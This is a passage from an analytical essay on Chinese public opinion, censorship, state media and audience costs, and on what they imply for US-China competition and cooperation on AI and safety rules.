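Jessica Chen Weiss, another political scientist, studied what people wanted their government to do rather than how attached they were to China. Kelley (2019), in *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, describes the five surveys Weiss used, from 1998 to 2016. Besides the Beijing survey, they covered nearly 2,600 urban adults, 358 members of the elite, 1,413 urban residents asked about maritime disputes, and 5,445 internet users. Majorities supported higher military spending and greater reliance on military strength,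 and were willing to send troops to reclaim disputed islands.

Weiss found that younger people were more hawkish than older ones, while Johnston found that they were less nationalist. Weiss suggests that both can be true, because people's sense of national identity is separate from the policies they support. A student may no longer think that China is better than other countries but still want it to take back an island.

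Hawkish answers also depend on the question's wording. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would drop by 20 percent if the question made clear that this meant fighting. American support for beating China in AI similarly depends on how pollsters describe the downsides.

### The price of backing down

Leaders who publicly threaten another country and then do nothing may lose support at home, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. Suppose 60% of the public approves of a leader who stays out of a dispute over an island, but only 45% approves if he first threatens to use force and then stays out. The audience cost is 15 points. He stays out in both cases, so the public is punishing him for the empty threat. Audience costs can be useful in a crisis, because a foreign government has more reason to believe a threat if the leader would lose support by abandoning it.

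Chinese leaders can't lose a national election, but rivals in the Party can use a humiliation against them, and angry citizens can cause unrest. Weiss says the leaders are "extremely afraid" of any criticism that could grow into a movement against the Party, partly because they find it hard to predict which criticism will.

Li and Chen (2018) tested for audience costs in survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Respondents expressed substantial disapproval of empty threats and commitments, mainly because they worried about damage to China's international reputation.

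In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the 2018 experiment on American attitudes to an arms race, report two experiments, one about an imaginary dispute and one that reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turned out to be empty. They also approved more of restraint when the government said that holding back would help China succeed later. A leader who chooses his words carefully can therefore gain approval by sounding tough, even if he does little.

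In a 2015 experiment described in *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Kai Quek and Johnston tested what happens when a leader has to make concessions. They asked people in China to consider a hypothetical conflict with Japan. A baseline group learned only that their leader had backed down, while others also learned how or why he had done so. The table gives their results.

| How the leader backs down | Approval compared with the baseline |
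|---|---|
| Promises economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Says that China is a peaceful nation | Higher |
| Cites the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepts mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| Gives in to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

Real events support the same conclusion. Weiss and Dafoe were surveying internet users when the US Navy sailed through disputed parts of the South China Sea in October 2015 and January 2016. Approval of the Chinese government dipped after each patrol (Weiss 2016, *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*). So American pressure may make it harder for Beijing to compromise, even on something the public would otherwise accept.

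If the Chinese public reacts to concessions on AI as it does to concessions on territory, Beijing could win public support for an agreement to slow down AI by presenting it as good for China's development or by signing it at the United Nations. Support would be harder to win if Washington appeared to have forced the agreement by cutting off chips. This is an inference from experiments about military threats and islands. People may not care about the size of a training run as they do about land, and many might never hear of a concession on AI.

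Audience costs also require a public commitment, and Beijing has never publicly promised to reach AGI first. Its closest commitment is the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is vague enough for officials to claim success whatever happens. Trump has made global dominance in AI an official goal, so he may have more to lose from backing down than Xi does.

### Why Beijing allows some protests and stops others

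*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) explains how an authoritarian government can use protesters to make its threats more believable. Anti-foreign protests are dangerous for the Party because crowds that gather to denounce America may turn on their own leaders, and breaking them up makes the leaders look unpatriotic. Allowing protests anyway shows foreign governments that a concession would be risky for Beijing, while stopping them early signals that it wants room to compromise.

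In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese authorities let students besiege the American embassy in Beijing. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, they kept people off the streets. Under Xi they have mostly done the same. Police stopped protests over disputes with the Philippines in 2012 and with Vietnam in 2014, and guarded the Philippine embassy in 2016 when an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea. Weiss says the government encourages patriotic feeling through the media but keeps it online.

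Signaling resolve through public opinion doesn't always have the effect Beijing might want. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* describes a study in which foreign policy experts from several countries considered a hypothetical crisis with China. American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down. After hearing about Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But Chinese publicity about the crisis was more likely to make experts approve a military response than to make them cautious.

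American chip controls haven't set off protests like those of 1999. Perhaps few people in China are angry enough to march about semiconductors, or perhaps they know that the police would stop them. Either way, Beijing hasn't used protests to show Washington that China can't compromise on AI.

### What the censors remove

Chinese censors turned out to be less interested in opinions than many scholars had assumed, which weakens what looks like the best evidence that the state produces public opinion. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then checked each post repeatedly to see whether it was still there. The system could get to posts first because it was automatic, while censors mostly read posts by hand.

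The researchers chose 85 topics of high, medium or low political sensitivity, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. They collected nearly 3.7 million posts from the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of 127,283. They tested whether the censors were protecting the government's image by removing criticism, or preventing people from organizing by removing posts that might bring crowds together, whatever those posts said about the government.

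The second theory fitted the data much better. Censors were no more likely to remove posts that viciously criticized leaders and policies than other posts. But during events that could lead to protests, they removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of Ai Weiwei's arrest in April 2011, when posts about him surged and censorship rose sharply.

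Chinese leaders' efforts to keep people from organizing partly support both the view that public opinion constrains the state and the view that it follows the state. Leaders who try this hard must think the public could hurt them. But if they succeed, discontent stays scattered and puts little pressure on them. Criticism that stays online may also help officials notice a problem before anyone protests about it.

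The study covered blogs and forums, not Weibo or WeChat. It measured only what censors deleted after publication, so it missed posts that keyword filters had blocked and posts that people had been too nervous to write. Xi came to power after the data ended, and his censors may be less tolerant of criticism.

If the same rule still holds, censors would probably leave up a post complaining that a chatbot had replaced the writer at work, but delete one asking laid-off colleagues to meet outside the company. They would also delete a call to march against Nvidia, even if its author were a loyal nationalist. These are only predictions, because nobody has published a comparable study of posts about AI.

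### What state media tell the public about AI

Chinese state media tell people that their country is competing with America, but the official account of AI differs from the American race narrative. The economic planners' comparison of AI to electricity appeared in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Transformer quotes their prediction of an "intelligence-driven era", which is about modernization rather than victory. State media have also carried warnings about superintelligence, including the *Qiushi* article of November 2026.

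Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative", in which one lab reaches a frontier and begins a new era for humanity. He doesn't see that kind of "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. This is an expert's judgement rather than a count of articles. Someone could check it by counting how many People's Daily articles on AI mention the United States, a race or AGI, using a random sample from each year since 2017.

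DeepSeek's success was easier to present as a contest. After the company released R1 in January 2025, the network analysis firm Graphika found Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media promoting the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance in AI. Some posts were on Chinese platforms, but many were on X and Facebook, which China blocks, so the campaign was partly aimed at foreigners. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* considers whether governments run such campaigns to mobilize people, threaten a rival, distract the public or calm it down. Praise for DeepSeek might have both encouraged Chinese engineers and signaled to Washington that its chip controls weren't working.

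Beijing presents US export controls as an attempt to hold China back and has denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. Surveys suggest that most Chinese people believe America is trying to contain their country.

The Chinese government may have a reason to avoid talk of a race. Weiss thinks leaders with a hawkish public should avoid creating expectations they can't meet. Since China has far less computing power than America, a government that announced a race to AGI would risk losing it in front of its own public. A story about useful AI and foreign obstruction is safer, because officials can credit the Party for progress and blame America for delays. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why the official message is calmer than the American one.

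### How people want China to answer chip controls

One survey comes close to testing how much freedom public opinion leaves Chinese leaders on chip policy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Carter Center and Emory University asked 2,506 Chinese adults how China should respond if the United States kept restricting chip exports. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 40% preferred to restrict exports of rare earths, metals needed for many high-tech products. Another 35% wanted more investment in China's chip industry, 21% wanted to get around the controls through other countries, and only 4% wanted to negotiate.

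If public opinion constrains leaders, this result should worry an official who wants a deal. In the same survey, 62% wanted China to retaliate in a trade war even if this harmed its own economy. But respondents chose a single favourite response to the chip controls, and those who picked rare earths may have seen them as leverage for a better deal. Most (57%) expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement, and only 5% expected China to make great concessions.

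The answers also fit the view that opinion follows the state. Beijing had restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and the Carter Center notes that the public's favourite response was the one that had already worked. People may have learned this preference from state media. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need survey answers from before Beijing acted, or would have to wait until Beijing changes its policy and see whether public opinion changes too.

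People under 40 were slightly less likely to favour retaliation than those over 40 (57% against 63%). Weiss found the opposite for military force, which younger people were more likely to support. The surveys are about ten years apart and asked about different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a more aggressive younger generation will push China into an AI race.

### Children, jobs and AI rules

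Public worries might influence Chinese AI policy more at home than in foreign affairs. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. The draft required companies to warn people against excessive use and to get a guardian's consent before offering children emotional companionship. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

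The draft addressed parents' worries, and large majorities in Chinese surveys want the government to regulate AI. But regulators would probably have written something similar even if parents had been indifferent, because the Party had its own reasons to act. It wants to control what chatbots tell people, and it has long supervised children's use of technology. In 2021, for example, it limited them to three hours of online games a week. It is also worried about the country's low birth rate, and people with AI partners may be less likely to have children.

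Chinese regulators usually invite public comments on draft rules, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing the drafts with the final rules and asking who wanted each change. If regulators tightened the limits for children after parents complained, and kept the tighter limits after companies objected, that would be good evidence of public influence.

The rules on companion chatbots, whoever prompted them, show that Beijing will restrict its own AI companies while competing with America. Beijing may not share the concern an American opponent of regulation might raise, that such rules would help the other side, though these limits do little to slow research on AGI.

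Job losses could be more dangerous for the Party than harm to children. Laid-off workers share a grievance and often know each other, so they can organize, which is what the censors in the 2011 study were trying to prevent. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless taxis were taking their work, and the argument spread across Chinese social media, but Baidu kept the service running. The case shows that complaints alone may not stop such a service, though we can't infer from one local dispute how leaders would respond to mass unemployment.

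If fear of job losses did begin to constrain Beijing, it would mainly affect the official plan to spread AI through the economy, because that plan would replace workers in factories and offices. A lab trying to build AGI employs few people and displaces none until it succeeds. Public pressure could therefore slow China's everyday use of AI without affecting any race to AGI.

### How American race talk is received in China

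American talk of a race could strengthen the people in China who want one. The main evidence is the complaint by a Chinese participant at the Shanghai meeting that Trump's AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules. Samm Sacks, a New America scholar who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House released the plan, relayed the complaint to Transformer.

The complaint is plausible, because someone who proposes limits on Chinese AI has to answer colleagues who say that America has just announced that it intends to dominate. But it comes from one unnamed participant, who may have had a reason to blame Washington for a difficulty that began in Beijing. Sacks also already doubted that rivalry was the right way to think about AI, and gives no example of an official who changed his mind or a safety rule that failed.

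Parallel experiments on ordinary people in China and the United States provide some indirect support. Quek helped run them, and the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarizes them. In both countries, people responded in ways that fit the security dilemma. The researchers also found that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire when they feel it threatens their identity or goals. An American official's explanation that "dominance" only means selling more software might not reassure anyone in Beijing.

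Quek and Johnston's work on backing down suggests that safety rules should be easier to defend if they look like China's own choice than if they look like a concession to a country demanding dominance. Chinese supporters of guardrails might therefore do better to talk about development and social stability than about an agreement with America. However, Quek and Johnston tested the public, while these supporters mostly have to persuade officials, who may care more about chips and budgets than about who seems to be giving in.

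Race talk has a more visible effect on Americans who want to cooperate. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. The head of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. Chinese scientists who want safety rules need to show their government that America might reciprocate, and attacks like these make that harder.

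So far, though, American rhetoric has not stopped talk of caution in China. *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion more than a year after the Action Plan, and the rules on human-like services also came after the plan. Chinese advocates of safety might have achieved more without American talk of dominance, but outsiders can't easily tell because they hear very little of the arguments inside Chinese ministries and companies.
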